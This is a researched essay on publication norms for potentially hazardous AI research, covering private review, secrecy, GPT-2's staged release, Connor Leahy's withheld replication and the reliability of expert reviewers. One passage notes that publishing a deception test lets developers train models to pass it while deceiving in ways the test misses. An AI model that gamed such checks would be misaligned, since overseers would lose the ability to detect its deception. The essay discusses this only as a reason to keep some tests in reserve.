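Outsiders may also be able to tell a worried researcher that an idea isn't dangerous. Beren had often heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous, only to learn later that it had been in the public literature for years, with very mixed evidence that it worked. He thought secrecy encouraged this mistake. Someone who considers an idea too dangerous to pursue has little reason to search the literature for it or run experiments to test it. A gap in the literature also proves little, since researchers rarely publish failures and several doctoral students may have tried the idea and given up.

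A commenter on the LessWrong extract offered a possible example, stressing that it was second-hand. As the commenter understood it, people at Conjecture had thought of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step, and had decided it was hazardous. Public papers describing the technique appeared shortly afterwards. If the story is true, Conjecture was right that the idea was powerful but wrong to think its silence would keep the idea from others for long.

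The earlier comparison between asking first and publishing at once depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the harm is again a hundred times as bad as the delay and reviewers catch half of the harmful results, asking first is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If Beren's experience is typical, many of the ideas that worry researchers may have a lower chance of harm than that.

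But other people lose little by not hearing a wrong idea. If delaying it does only a tenth as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.2%, and asking first is again worthwhile for most serious worries. Most of the remaining harm falls on the person who had the idea. Beren argued that without feedback, people never learn to tell a good idea from one that merely sounds good. They come to believe that dangerous ideas are easy to find, so they keep even more secret.

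If researchers disclose only part of their work, others may be able to correct only some of its errors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, cites an argument by Charnock and colleagues that outside evaluators miss more problems when developers limit their access. The survey compares limiting access to withholding code, which stops other researchers from reproducing a scientific result.

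Full publication does not guarantee that anyone will examine the danger. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Thirty-one acknowledged that the work was dual-use, but only seven of those 31 offered a specific countermeasure, such as reporting a flaw, restricting access to the code or advising defenders on attacks by language models. Counting generic advice raises the number to 16. Papers that released their code or prompts acknowledged dual use more often than papers that withheld them (70% against 44%), so many of these researchers saw the risk and released the material anyway. The review covers only what authors wrote, and readers may have corrected them later. Still, a researcher who publishes so that everyone can judge the risk is relying on readers to do work that most authors in this field have not done.

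### Researchers with no trusted contacts

Private review has least to offer isolated people such as porby's researcher. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) discusses this for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out exactly what computations a neural network performs. Newcomers often cannot get documents that circulate only in small groups. Publishing is also the most obvious way for an unknown researcher to get an organisation's attention, and academics need publications for their careers. Newcomers who keep a result private also lack the colleagues who would give a well-connected researcher advice and credit.

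Hobbhahn and Chan also asked several researchers for their opinions. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wanted a large and thriving field that included academics and people excited about capabilities. He accepted that this made "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis" because he thought interpretability was very important and still very weak.

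Nanda thought researchers should consider the risks before publishing, but he cared more about what they chose to work on. He thought a project was probably not worth doing if publishing its result would do direct harm. He suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He worried about direct effects like that, but thought tracing indirect ones, such as someone later building on a basic insight, was too difficult and paralysing to be worthwhile.

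He also thought that beginners worried far too much. He often met people working alone, without a mentor, who were very stressed about the harm their work might do. He wrote that a first project done this way is unlikely to produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan agreed, but told beginners who were really convinced there was a problem to contact someone more senior. Those beginners are then relying on private review again, and have to find a senior person who will answer.

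Nanda's advice suits most beginners because most have no evidence that their result is powerful. porby's researcher does have evidence, so the low odds that a typical beginner's result is powerful are not very reassuring. Fairness to newcomers is a good reason to give them access to reviewers, as porby's hub would have done, but a weaker reason to release something that looks dangerous.

Nanda's case for openness depended partly on interpretability getting much better. In 2023, he wrote that if the field stayed as weak as it was, people should give up and do something else. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to practical methods it could test on current models. This suggests that the deep insights some people feared in 2023 were slow to arrive, which in hindsight supports having published.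 But he had also expected methods for steering models to help both capabilities and alignment, so the practical work may more often raise the question of whether to publish.

### Decisions that outsiders cannot check

Reviewers who advise against publication often cannot explain why without revealing the result. In a small field, they may also be friends, depend on the same funders or work for the same employer, and nobody outside can tell whether this affected their advice.

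Beren thought these conditions made it too easy to claim that an idea was dangerous. Someone who makes this claim looks both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can show that the idea is worthless because nobody gets to see it. He compared this to a market where investors cannot bet against an overpriced asset. Access to secrets becomes a sign of status, and leaders can defend a decision by citing reasons too hazardous to share. A cynical leader could also use secrecy to keep staff from comparing notes, or to threaten a whistleblower. Beren said he had seen some of these problems himself but described no specific cases, so it is hard to know how common they are.

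Concern about secrecy in research is older than AI safety. Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor who had run an industrial research laboratory, argued against secrecy in general in *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay about military technology in peacetime. The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Openness also gives information to adversaries, but Kantrowitz believed an open society gains more from it than they do.

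Kantrowitz's main argument against secrecy was that it protects what he called cherished errors. These errors serve someone's prestige, politics or finances, so correcting them leads to a dispute, whereas people can correct ordinary errors without embarrassing anyone powerful. In open science, the dispute takes place in journals and at public meetings, but in a secret project it becomes a political contest that the more powerful side tends to win. He thought this did the most damage to ambitious projects, because small improvements need little new knowledge and involve few serious mistakes.

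Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts institutions. A 1982 executive order prohibited US officials from classifying information to hide crimes or inefficiency or to avoid embarrassment, and he inferred from the prohibition that people use secrecy for these purposes. Conjecture's policy had a similar exclusion, but outsiders cannot easily check whether anyone follows either rule.

Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work for a while. People in a new organisation, such as those that American scientists set up at the start of the Second World War, bring habits from open science and may not tolerate abuse. Corruption spreads later, as people see others benefit from it and go unpunished. If he was right, a month-long confidential review does little damage, but a committee that has made secret decisions for ten years deserves more suspicion.

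Other critics of government secrecy emphasised its effects on judgement and trust. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* recounts Daniel Patrick Moynihan's argument that secrecy kept the US government from assessing the Soviet Union accurately. *Security Classification of Information* suggests that unnecessary secrecy about fallout from nuclear tests probably contributed to the American public's loss of confidence in the Atomic Energy Commission. Even Edward Teller wanted less secrecy and a time limit on it, according to *Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy*, which he prepared for a 1989 meeting at a nuclear weapons laboratory.

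But Kantrowitz gave few examples, and history does not clearly show that secret institutions keep getting worse. Private companies routinely develop products in secret, although competition may make them suffer for their mistakes sooner than a government agency would. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, has also worked in secret for decades without obvious decline.

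Kantrowitz thought an objection from Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, supported his argument. Inman had objected to a handful of mathematicians doing open research on codes, because it might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. He was in effect admitting that large secret agencies abroad could miss what a few outsiders would find. Kantrowitz asked why the same would not be true of the NSA.

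Some writers who value openness also see dangers in it. Aftergood (2006), in *The Limits of Transparency*, called it the best available antidote to official corruption, but reported Kristin Lord's argument that publishing facts about a country's military may expose weaknesses and encourage stronger countries to attack. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, thought more openness in AI looked mostly beneficial in the short term, but found its later effects harder to judge. Kantrowitz, by contrast, thought secrecy looked better in the short term. Both could be right if secrecy slowly damages institutions while the technology becomes more dangerous to share.

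Reviewers can let outsiders partly check a refusal without releasing the result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* asks researchers who withhold material to list it, justify the decision, explain how others can get access and state what would make them reconsider. It also requires researchers to disclose their funding and conflicts of interest. If reviewers followed the same rules, outsiders could at least notice that a reviewer had a stake in the outcome, or that nobody had revisited an old refusal. As with delayed release, though, the list entry could itself be an idea hazard.

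### When most readers work on capabilities

Most people who read a public AI result are trying to make AI more capable, or have careers that reward them for it. Hobbhahn and Chan conceded this. They knew of two capabilities papers motivated mainly by Anthropic's research on induction heads, which are components of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text.

Defenders of publication reply that its benefit to each field should be measured relative to the field's size, not by the number of readers. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that publishing greatly helps interpretability's relative progress because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. To use invented numbers, suppose that 300 people work on alignment and 30,000 on capabilities. A published tool saves 100 alignment researchers a tenth of a year each and 1,000 capabilities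 researchers a hundredth of a year each. Each field gains ten years of work, which is 3.3% of a year's effort in alignment but only 0.03% in capabilities.

Publishing and letting everyone judge works for tools and findings that save individual researchers some time. It doesn't work for a training method that everyone can adopt, because the benefit of making all training 10% cheaper grows in proportion to the size of the field. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a few such findings would account for most of the good and harm that publishing does. Someone who has published five minor results without harm should therefore not conclude that a major one will be safe.

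A second defence is the record so far. Apart from the two papers that cited induction heads, Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpretability had led to very few gains in capabilities, and that most gains had come from trial and error and broad insights. But Lucius, another researcher they consulted, thought this was because interpretability was still so bad. He expected alignment to require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand that was about as good as GPT-2, and thought that much insight would carry a high risk of massive improvements in capabilities. If he was right, we can infer little from the good record about what to do once the research succeeds.

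A third argument for publishing is that it can draw people away from capabilities work. One commenter, an academic at the University of Melbourne, had colleagues who would publish a stream of papers whatever happened, and would rather they published on interpretability. The commenter admitted that these colleagues would probably choose dual-use topics, but still thought this would be progress. Someone replying on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* preferred invitation-only workshops, which they thought would recruit people with much less risk. But organisers tend to invite people they already know, so these workshops do little for the newcomers whom publication is supposed to help.

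The commenters disagreed about how much was at stake. One thought publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%. Another agreed that the effect could be substantial, but thought the proposed restrictions would do more harm than good because they would also slow interpretability.

AI systems that can do research may make openness riskier. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that openness may favour attackers for some risks, particularly biological ones, and that unconditional scientific transparency may no longer be viable. Shevlane and Dafoe thought publication most helps people who can apply a finding but could not have made it, and an AI agent that can carry out the methods in a paper would enlarge that group.

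Hobbhahn and Chan recommended publishing a finding widely if it had little potential to advance capabilities, and showing riskier findings to a small number of trusted people and organisations first.

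## The case for widening the audience in steps

A researcher who follows that recommendation first shares the work with a few readers, then decides again before sharing it with each larger audience. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* describes four audiences, from smallest to largest.

| Form of release | Who is likely to read it |
|---|---|
| Private document | a small circle whom the author trusts to keep it confidential, usually without newcomers |
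| Post on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum | anyone, though probably with a higher share of people who care about alignment than any other public venue |
| Preprint | academics as well, who rarely count blog posts as research |
| Paper at a leading conference | the largest and most varied readership |

The argument for widening the audience in steps is that a project gets most of its benefit from the first, small audiences, while most of the risk comes with the larger ones that follow. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a project's direct benefit to alignment comes mostly from a fairly small community working on similar problems. Wider publication adds vaguer benefits, such as drawing people into the field, and personal ones, such as citations. Each larger audience also contains more people who would use the work to make AI more powerful.

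The number of steps worth taking depends on how much benefit is lost to each delay. In the earlier example, where one result in twenty is harmful and reviewers catch half of the harmful ones, a first round of review prevents 2.5 units of expected harm and loses 0.95 units of benefit through delay. A second, independent round can catch only what the first missed, so it prevents 1.25 units for the same loss. A third prevents about 0.6 and isn't worthwhile. But if the small circle already provides three quarters of the safety benefit, each later delay loses only about 0.24 units, and even a fourth round is worthwhile. This calculation assumes that each circle's mistakes are independent of the others', and it ignores leaks.

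Hobbhahn and Chan also ranked kinds of interpretability work by risk. They thought foundational insights had the greatest potential for harm because these can lead to major changes in how people design or train models. Techniques for detecting something inside a model, such as probing (testing whether its internal activity represents a given concept), seemed less risky to them. They saw very little risk in further evidence for a known finding, such as another example of a circuit (a group of components that together perform a task). They did not match these kinds of work to audiences, but their ranking suggests starting a foundational insight in a private document and submitting another example of a circuit straight to a conference.

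The ranking covers only capabilities, but the same post describes another danger. If researchers publish a good test for deception, developers may train their models to pass it, which gives no protection against forms of deception the test doesn't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan wanted to keep some tests in reserve for this reason. A deception detector based on probing could therefore rank as fairly safe and still be unwise to publish.

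Of the four steps, moving from a private document to a public post matters most, because anyone can copy a forum post. After that, a researcher can slow the spread of an idea by not promoting it, but can't stop it. A popular Twitter thread brought one of Nanda's posts to many academics who would not otherwise have seen it.

### Disagreement among the researchers consulted

Hobbhahn and Chan advised anyone unsure about a project to ask someone more senior or to read the opinions the two had collected. Those opinions differ so much that the answer would depend on whom the researcher asked.

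One of the researchers consulted, identified only as Richard, thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He put the risk of publishing it far down the list of things the field should care about, and suspected that people who objected were following a moral rule more than estimating consequences. Lucius, who expected successful interpretability to bring large gains in capabilities, wanted the field to prepare for that success. He saw little infrastructure for researchers at different organisations to talk with some security and trust. He suggested vetting and confidentiality agreements, or at least promises kept as a matter of honour, and warned that building these later could waste time when it was most valuable.

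Stephen Casper, another of the researchers, pointed out that many methods for making a network easier to interpret also make it worse at its task. He thought these methods might be especially important to publish, though he made exceptions for some network designs and for tools that edit what a model has learned. He also thought that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it, because other people can misuse or copy it. He wanted any risky work to be done by people who would not profit from a resulting windfall.

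Casper's advice, which resembles Nanda's, works best when a researcher is choosing a project. It cannot help with a dangerous result that someone has already stumbled on, as porby's researcher has, but it applies to the next experiment. The researcher could decide not to test the trick on a larger model, for example, or not to look for ways to strengthen it.

One commenter on the post doubted that anyone could sort interpretability work by how much it helps safety versus capability. The commenter argued that understanding a network helps people align it and make it more capable in roughly equal measure, and that any exceptions become clear only years after publication. The commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. If that is right, a researcher cannot use the expected balance to choose an audience, and the case for widening the audience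 in steps depends on learning something between steps.

Another exchange suggested that the benefit of publishing may shrink as results become more powerful. Someone asked a commenter who favoured publication whether they would release a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network. The commenter found the case unclear, because they wanted to publish interpretability research mainly to speed up progress in the field, and such a tool would leave little work to do.

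### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a well-documented attempt to widen access in steps and learn between them. GPT-2 was a set of four models that generated text by predicting the next word. OpenAI worried that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) is OpenAI's account of the process.

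| Release in 2019 | Model size (parameters) | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | the first announcement |
| May | 355 million | samples of text from all four models |
| August | 774 million | a first report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | an updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The timetable for GPT-2's release looks more deliberate in hindsight than it did at first. In February 2019, OpenAI said it was not releasing the trained model. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI changed its position to a "staged release" in May, and ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) dates the last step to Tuesday 5 November.

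OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to GPT-2. Some signed an agreement not to use the model commercially, and some used a secure interface to generate text. Cornell University studied how easily people fall for machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists could misuse the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower set of documents.

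In the Cornell research, people rated the credibility of news text from the three larger models at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. OpenAI said the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest model. The researchers also found that readers often noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

Middlebury's results were more worrying. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and showed that the models could produce propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text, but it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing. So even if it flagged only one or two per cent of an account's posts, investigators would have reason to suspect that the account was using a language model.

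OpenAI also watched public forums where malicious users gathered. Solaiman and colleagues reported that some people discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical skill and no sign of writing code for it. The researchers thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted these discussions, which had declined by mid-May. This looks like a small case of Bostrom's attention hazard, since OpenAI's warning about misuse had helped draw attention to it.

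Each agreement with a partner required detailed negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard way of sharing a model would suit everyone. They also recognised that every additional partner made a leak or a hack more likely. Researchers from Cornell and Middlebury co-authored OpenAI's report, which is normal for a collaboration but makes their work a less independent check. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

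### What the critics said, and who was right

Critics thought OpenAI had shown no evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. According to the encyclopedia article *GPT 2*, one response called the decision to withhold the full model the "opposite of open". An open letter in the online magazine The Gradient asked OpenAI to release it. The letter compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, arguing that society had coped with faked photographs because everyone knew that Photoshop existed. The magazine also published a defence of withholding the model, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which discussed a flood of fake comments to an American regulator about Internet policy. People had recognised the comments as fake because they followed nearly identical templates, but a model like GPT-2 could word each one differently and create the appearance of a consensus.

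In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put the critics' case into practice by publishing a model similar to the full GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they wrote that they had no previous experience with language models, so many other people could do the same. They also argued that large language models were the best available way to detect machine-written text, and that releasing one would help defenders.

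There was a strong argument that secrecy would not work for long once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, and OpenAI itself came to accept it. In August the company noted that several organisations had already built systems capable of training a model as large as its biggest, so its influence over the timing was weakening well before November.

The argument about defence was weaker. OpenAI built a detector from RoBERTa, a smaller language model that does not generate text. It recognised the largest GPT-2's writing about 95% of the time, better than detectors made from GPT-2 models of similar size. The detector needed samples from the large model, because training on a small model's text worked less well. But OpenAI had released such samples in May, six months before the model itself, so defenders could use them without anyone else gaining the ability to produce new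 text. OpenAI still thought 95% was too low to rely on the detector alone, and admitted that publishing it would help people evade it.

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That suggests the February warning exaggerated the risk from amateurs, who had been free to use the smaller models for months. It is much weaker evidence about governments and sophisticated criminals, whom OpenAI could not easily monitor. The final delay had little to do with danger. Other groups had released larger models since August, and OpenAI kept to its plan partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

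GPT-2's staged release is also an imperfect precedent for publishing an idea. OpenAI could release a weaker version, watch what people did with it, and use what it learned to judge the stronger one. A training method usually has no harmless small version, because someone who understands it on a small model can try it on a large one. A wider audience therefore gets the whole method at once. The equivalent of GPT-2's smaller models would have to be something made with the method, such as text from a model trained with it.

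### Connor Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy, who later led Conjecture, was an undergraduate in Munich when he tried to reproduce the largest GPT-2. Google lent him the computing power, and he estimated spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he announced that he would release the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had already published his code and a smaller version of the model, which was still slightly larger than any OpenAI had released.

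Leahy argued his case at length in a separate essay and invited people to change his mind. Three OpenAI staff members talked to him for about an hour, which he found helpful but not convincing. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, had more effect. Leahy still held most of his views about GPT-2, but he came to think that his choice would influence how researchers treated a more dangerous system later. He wanted people to be able to delay a release over safety concerns without losing standing, even if the concerns proved mistaken. On 13 June, he announced that he would keep the model private.

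Leahy also learned from the discussion that his model was much weaker than he had thought. In an *Addendum* to his decision, he explained that he had made several mistakes in evaluating it, including mixing test data with training data. With help from OpenAI, he compared his model with OpenAI's on three standard tests of predicting text, where lower scores are better. OpenAI's model scored 18.7, 8.6 and 36.5, while his scored 43.8, 109.5 and 202.3. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. He withheld it anyway, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because releasing it would undermine his argument.

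Readers on LessWrong disagreed about Leahy's approach. One thought it would have been cooperative to write to OpenAI privately and go public only after several days without a reply. But Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if the announcement had been private. Another reader thought that respectful attention from prestigious people had influenced Leahy as much as their arguments. That may be partly true, though Leahy had not changed his mind after talking to OpenAI, the most prestigious of them.

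A public deadline was evidently a good way for an unknown researcher to get reviewers. It worked because the announcement revealed little. Everyone already knew that GPT-2 existed and roughly how OpenAI had built it, so Leahy could describe his result openly while withholding the one file in dispute. But under his deadline, his judgement alone would have decided the matter if the arguments had failed to persuade him, as in the unilateralist's curse.

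### Showing part of a result

In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, published six recommendations on responsible publication for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It asks researchers to imagine that a year has passed and they regret publishing, then to imagine that they regret not publishing, and to explain what went wrong in each case. It also encourages them to consider releasing the parts of a result separately.

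A researcher can describe what a method achieves without explaining how it works. This lets others judge how important the result is, and it works best when the effect is unsurprising and the danger lies in the details of the method. It is a poor fit for porby's trick, because the effect is itself an idea hazard, which is dangerous to share even without those details.

Reviewers can also divide the work, with one checking the data, another the code, and a third the trained model through an interface that limits how much anyone can use it, so that nobody has enough to reproduce the result. But they may miss a danger that appears only when someone combines the parts. The Partnership on AI described a hypothetical case in which an organisation withholds some of its work but misjudges which parts are safe to release, and a student reconstructs the rest.

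Setting a date keeps a temporary delay from becoming permanent. The Partnership on AI distinguished between committing in advance to a release date and committing only to a date for reconsidering. In Leahy's version, the researcher releases the work if nobody replies by the deadline, which puts pressure on critics to respond. This is reasonable when the likely harm is small, since reviewers who see no problem often don't answer. But it is reckless when the likely harm is large, because the right person may never have seen the message, so a researcher who hears nothing by the deadline should ask someone else.

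A researcher can also tie the release to an event. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposed that laboratories store sensitive papers in an encrypted, time-stamped archive and publish them when another team publishes something similar. If nobody does so within a set time, the researchers may choose to publish. The Partnership on AI instead suggested releasing when another group is close to publishing. If two groups hold the same result, each could then release it because it expects the other to. Under Wasil and colleagues' rule, neither publishes first until the time limit runs out.

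A time stamp also helps with credit, one of the main reasons people publish too early. In the seventeenth century, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram so that he could later prove he had found it first. Today, a researcher can do the same with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the string, but anyone who later sees the document can check that the two match. The hash will not secure full credit, though. Wasil and colleagues expected some of the citations and press coverage to go to whoever published openly.

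Managed access gives sensitive material only to approved people, as some archives of genetic data do. OpenAI did this with its four partners, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then letting them use several models on the same terms. Deciding whom to approve is difficult. The Partnership on AI noted that anyone can claim to be working on defences, that checking this takes resources, and that refusals bring accusations of gatekeeping. It saw a related problem with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a software flaw first tells whoever can fix it. When research produces a new ability instead, such as making realistic fake videos, there may be no obvious person to tell.

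Any of these arrangements can fail suddenly. Stability AI, which makes image generators, planned to let people use its Stable Diffusion model online before releasing the model itself. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the model 12 days after the online version appeared. The same paper estimated that serious research on a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

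### Review inside laboratories

Large laboratories have the staff to make review routine. Wasil and colleagues reported that a DeepMind committee met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. By 2023, Anthropic had said that it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, had suggested that the industry might need to stop publishing openly.

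Wasil and colleagues wanted each laboratory to add a board concerned specifically with catastrophic risk, with at least one member from each of the laboratory's technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would read abstracts first and let most papers through. It would then examine the rest within a fixed period, such as two weeks, and could recommend publishing a paper, withholding it or removing some details. Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten decisions to need a full review at the rate laboratories were then publishing. They also wanted researchers to put Casper's advice into practice by consulting the board before starting a project, when changing course is easier.

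Such a board has much better access to expertise than an isolated researcher, but its members work for the company whose papers they judge. Wasil and colleagues worried that members might expect retaliation for opposing a paper that senior leaders wanted to publish. The board they described would also consider the company's commercial interests as well as the risk of catastrophe, so if it held back a paper, outsiders could not tell which was the reason.

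Commercial interests can favor publishing, which attracts staff and investors, or secrecy, which keeps a useful method from competitors. The Partnership on AI warned that a company might adopt an overly restrictive policy in the name of responsibility when its real aim was to protect intellectual property. Often a company will have both motives, because a method that makes AI much more powerful is usually both valuable and dangerous.

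A company's later behaviour offers some evidence about its motives. If it withholds a safety finding because it fears misuse, it still has good reason to share the finding confidentially with safety researchers elsewhere, and little reason to stay silent once another group has published the same thing. Wasil and colleagues propose that laboratories write down their reasons when they store a paper and later publish the two together. A laboratory that did this regularly would give outsiders a record they could use to check its claims.

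### Taking porby's trick one step at a time

Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking would place porby's training trick among the riskiest results, because it changes how people train models. The researcher should therefore begin with a private document, but has no trusted group to send it to. Leahy's solution, a public announcement with a deadline, would reveal the effect.

A safer start is to find out whether the trick works. Leahy had as much hardware as OpenAI and a published paper to follow, and he still badly misjudged his model. A lone researcher whose small home-trained model beats a commercial one should suspect a similar mistake, such as test questions in the training data. An outside evaluator could supply new questions, and the researcher could run the model at home and return the answers. If the researcher did not mention the model's size, the evaluator would learn almost nothing dangerous,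 because good answers are remarkable only from a model that small.

If the result holds up, the researcher could publish a hash of the write-up to establish priority, then look for one senior person willing to promise confidentiality before hearing the details. Asking different people separate questions can help prepare for that conversation. For example, a safety researcher could judge the harmlessness scores, while someone who knows industrial AI could discuss in general terms how valuable faster generalisation would be. But someone other than the researcher eventually has to see both parts, because the danger comes from combining them.

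The next step would be to let a few organisations examine models trained with the trick, through an interface like the one OpenAI gave its partners. They could test whether the safety gains are real without learning the trick, but not whether the gains last in much larger models, unless the researcher taught them the trick or had the means to train such models alone. A forum post should wait until another group has published the trick or careful tests have shown that it is much weaker than it looked.

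## Whether safety researchers can judge work outside their own field

At every step, porby's researcher would depend on other people's opinions of an unfamiliar training method. To give a good opinion, a reviewer has to understand the method well enough to tell whether it works, foresee what others could build with it, and weigh the likely harm against the likely benefit.

Few people can judge all three of whether a technique works, which products would use it, and whether the world would be better off without it. Alignment researchers tend to be best at the third. Someone who has spent years thinking about how faster AI progress could go wrong may have a lot to say about a tenfold cut in training costs, but have no idea whether porby's trick would bring one. An engineer who trains large models for a living could probably tell fairly quickly whether the gains look real and which products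 would use them, but may never have considered whether they would be bad for the world.

Specialists often have an interest in publication too, because a more active field brings them citations, funding and better tools. The researchers who do the work know it best, but they are not neutral about it. The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 asked authors how likely their papers were to be accepted. The median estimate was about 70%, while the actual acceptance rate was about 26% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The survey was about quality rather than danger, but someone who overrates a paper will probably also overrate the benefits of releasing it.

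### How often expert reviewers agree

There is little direct evidence of how well reviewers judge the danger of AI research, but two large experiments measured how consistently they judge its quality. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS divided their reviewers into two groups and had both groups judge about a tenth of the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale, secretly copying each chosen paper and splitting its reviewers at random between the original and the copy.

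| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about 50% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but different reviewers would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The 2021 figure counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on about 27%.

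Some of this disagreement is harmless. Many papers were borderline, and if a near miss counts as agreement, the 2021 figure falls to 16%. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or an earlier paper with much the same idea. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. That is under 3% of the total, but it means that even a unanimous decision doesn't guarantee that another committee would agree.

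The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is discouraging for anyone who wants reviewers to spot dangerous results, because those are also rare and extreme.

Cortes and Lawrence then checked whether reviewers in 2014 had recognised the papers that turned out to matter. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between a paper's quality score and how often other researchers later cited it. Reviewers had also scored each paper's potential impact, which is closer to what a risk reviewer needs to know. These impact scores predicted citations only weakly, with a correlation of 0.16, and the correlation between the two committees' impact scores was only 0.27.

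For rejected papers, quality scores did correlate weakly with later citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper ended up with more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. A panel is therefore useful for reassuring the many beginners who worry about weak results, but less useful for finding the occasional powerful result.

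The experiments came closest to measuring judgements of risk in 2021, when reviewers could flag a paper for ethics review over concerns such as privacy, bias or inappropriate applications. One committee flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Committees flagging papers at random would have had fewer than one in common on average, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. But if every flag was justified and the committees noticed problems independently, each caught only about 13% of the papers that deserved a flag.

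In the earlier example, with one harmful result in twenty, reviewers who catch 13% of the harmful results prevent 0.65 units of expected harm at a loss of 0.95, so asking them first is not worthwhile. The 13% probably understates what reviewers can do. Beygelzimer and colleagues noted that reviewers were unsure which papers to flag, so many flags may have been mistaken, and ethics was a small part of a long review form. Someone who has agreed to consider only whether a result is dangerous should do better, though these figures don't show by how much.

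### Predicting which ideas will work

An idea's danger depends partly on whether it works, and researchers have begun to measure how well people can predict that. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published AI papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. They removed the results and asked which method had done better on a set of benchmarks.

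For the human side of the comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs from research on language models. About two thirds of the experts had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised the score to 60%, but Wen and colleagues could identify those experts only after seeing the answers.

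The result is strong evidence that knowing a field well doesn't make someone a reliable forecaster. It doesn't prove that experts know nothing about which ideas will work, because the sample is small and Wen and colleagues described these pairs as challenging. A panel whose true accuracy was 60% would score this badly about once in twelve attempts.

On average, an expert's answer matched the panel's majority 75% of the time, while five people guessing at random would match their own majority 69% of the time. Without that comparison, 75% looks like a fair degree of consensus, so nobody would have taken it as a warning either. Wen and colleagues also found that mathematically complex ideas often misled experts when the simpler idea worked better. A risk panel could easily make the same mistake, and worry about an elegant theory while approving a crude engineering trick.

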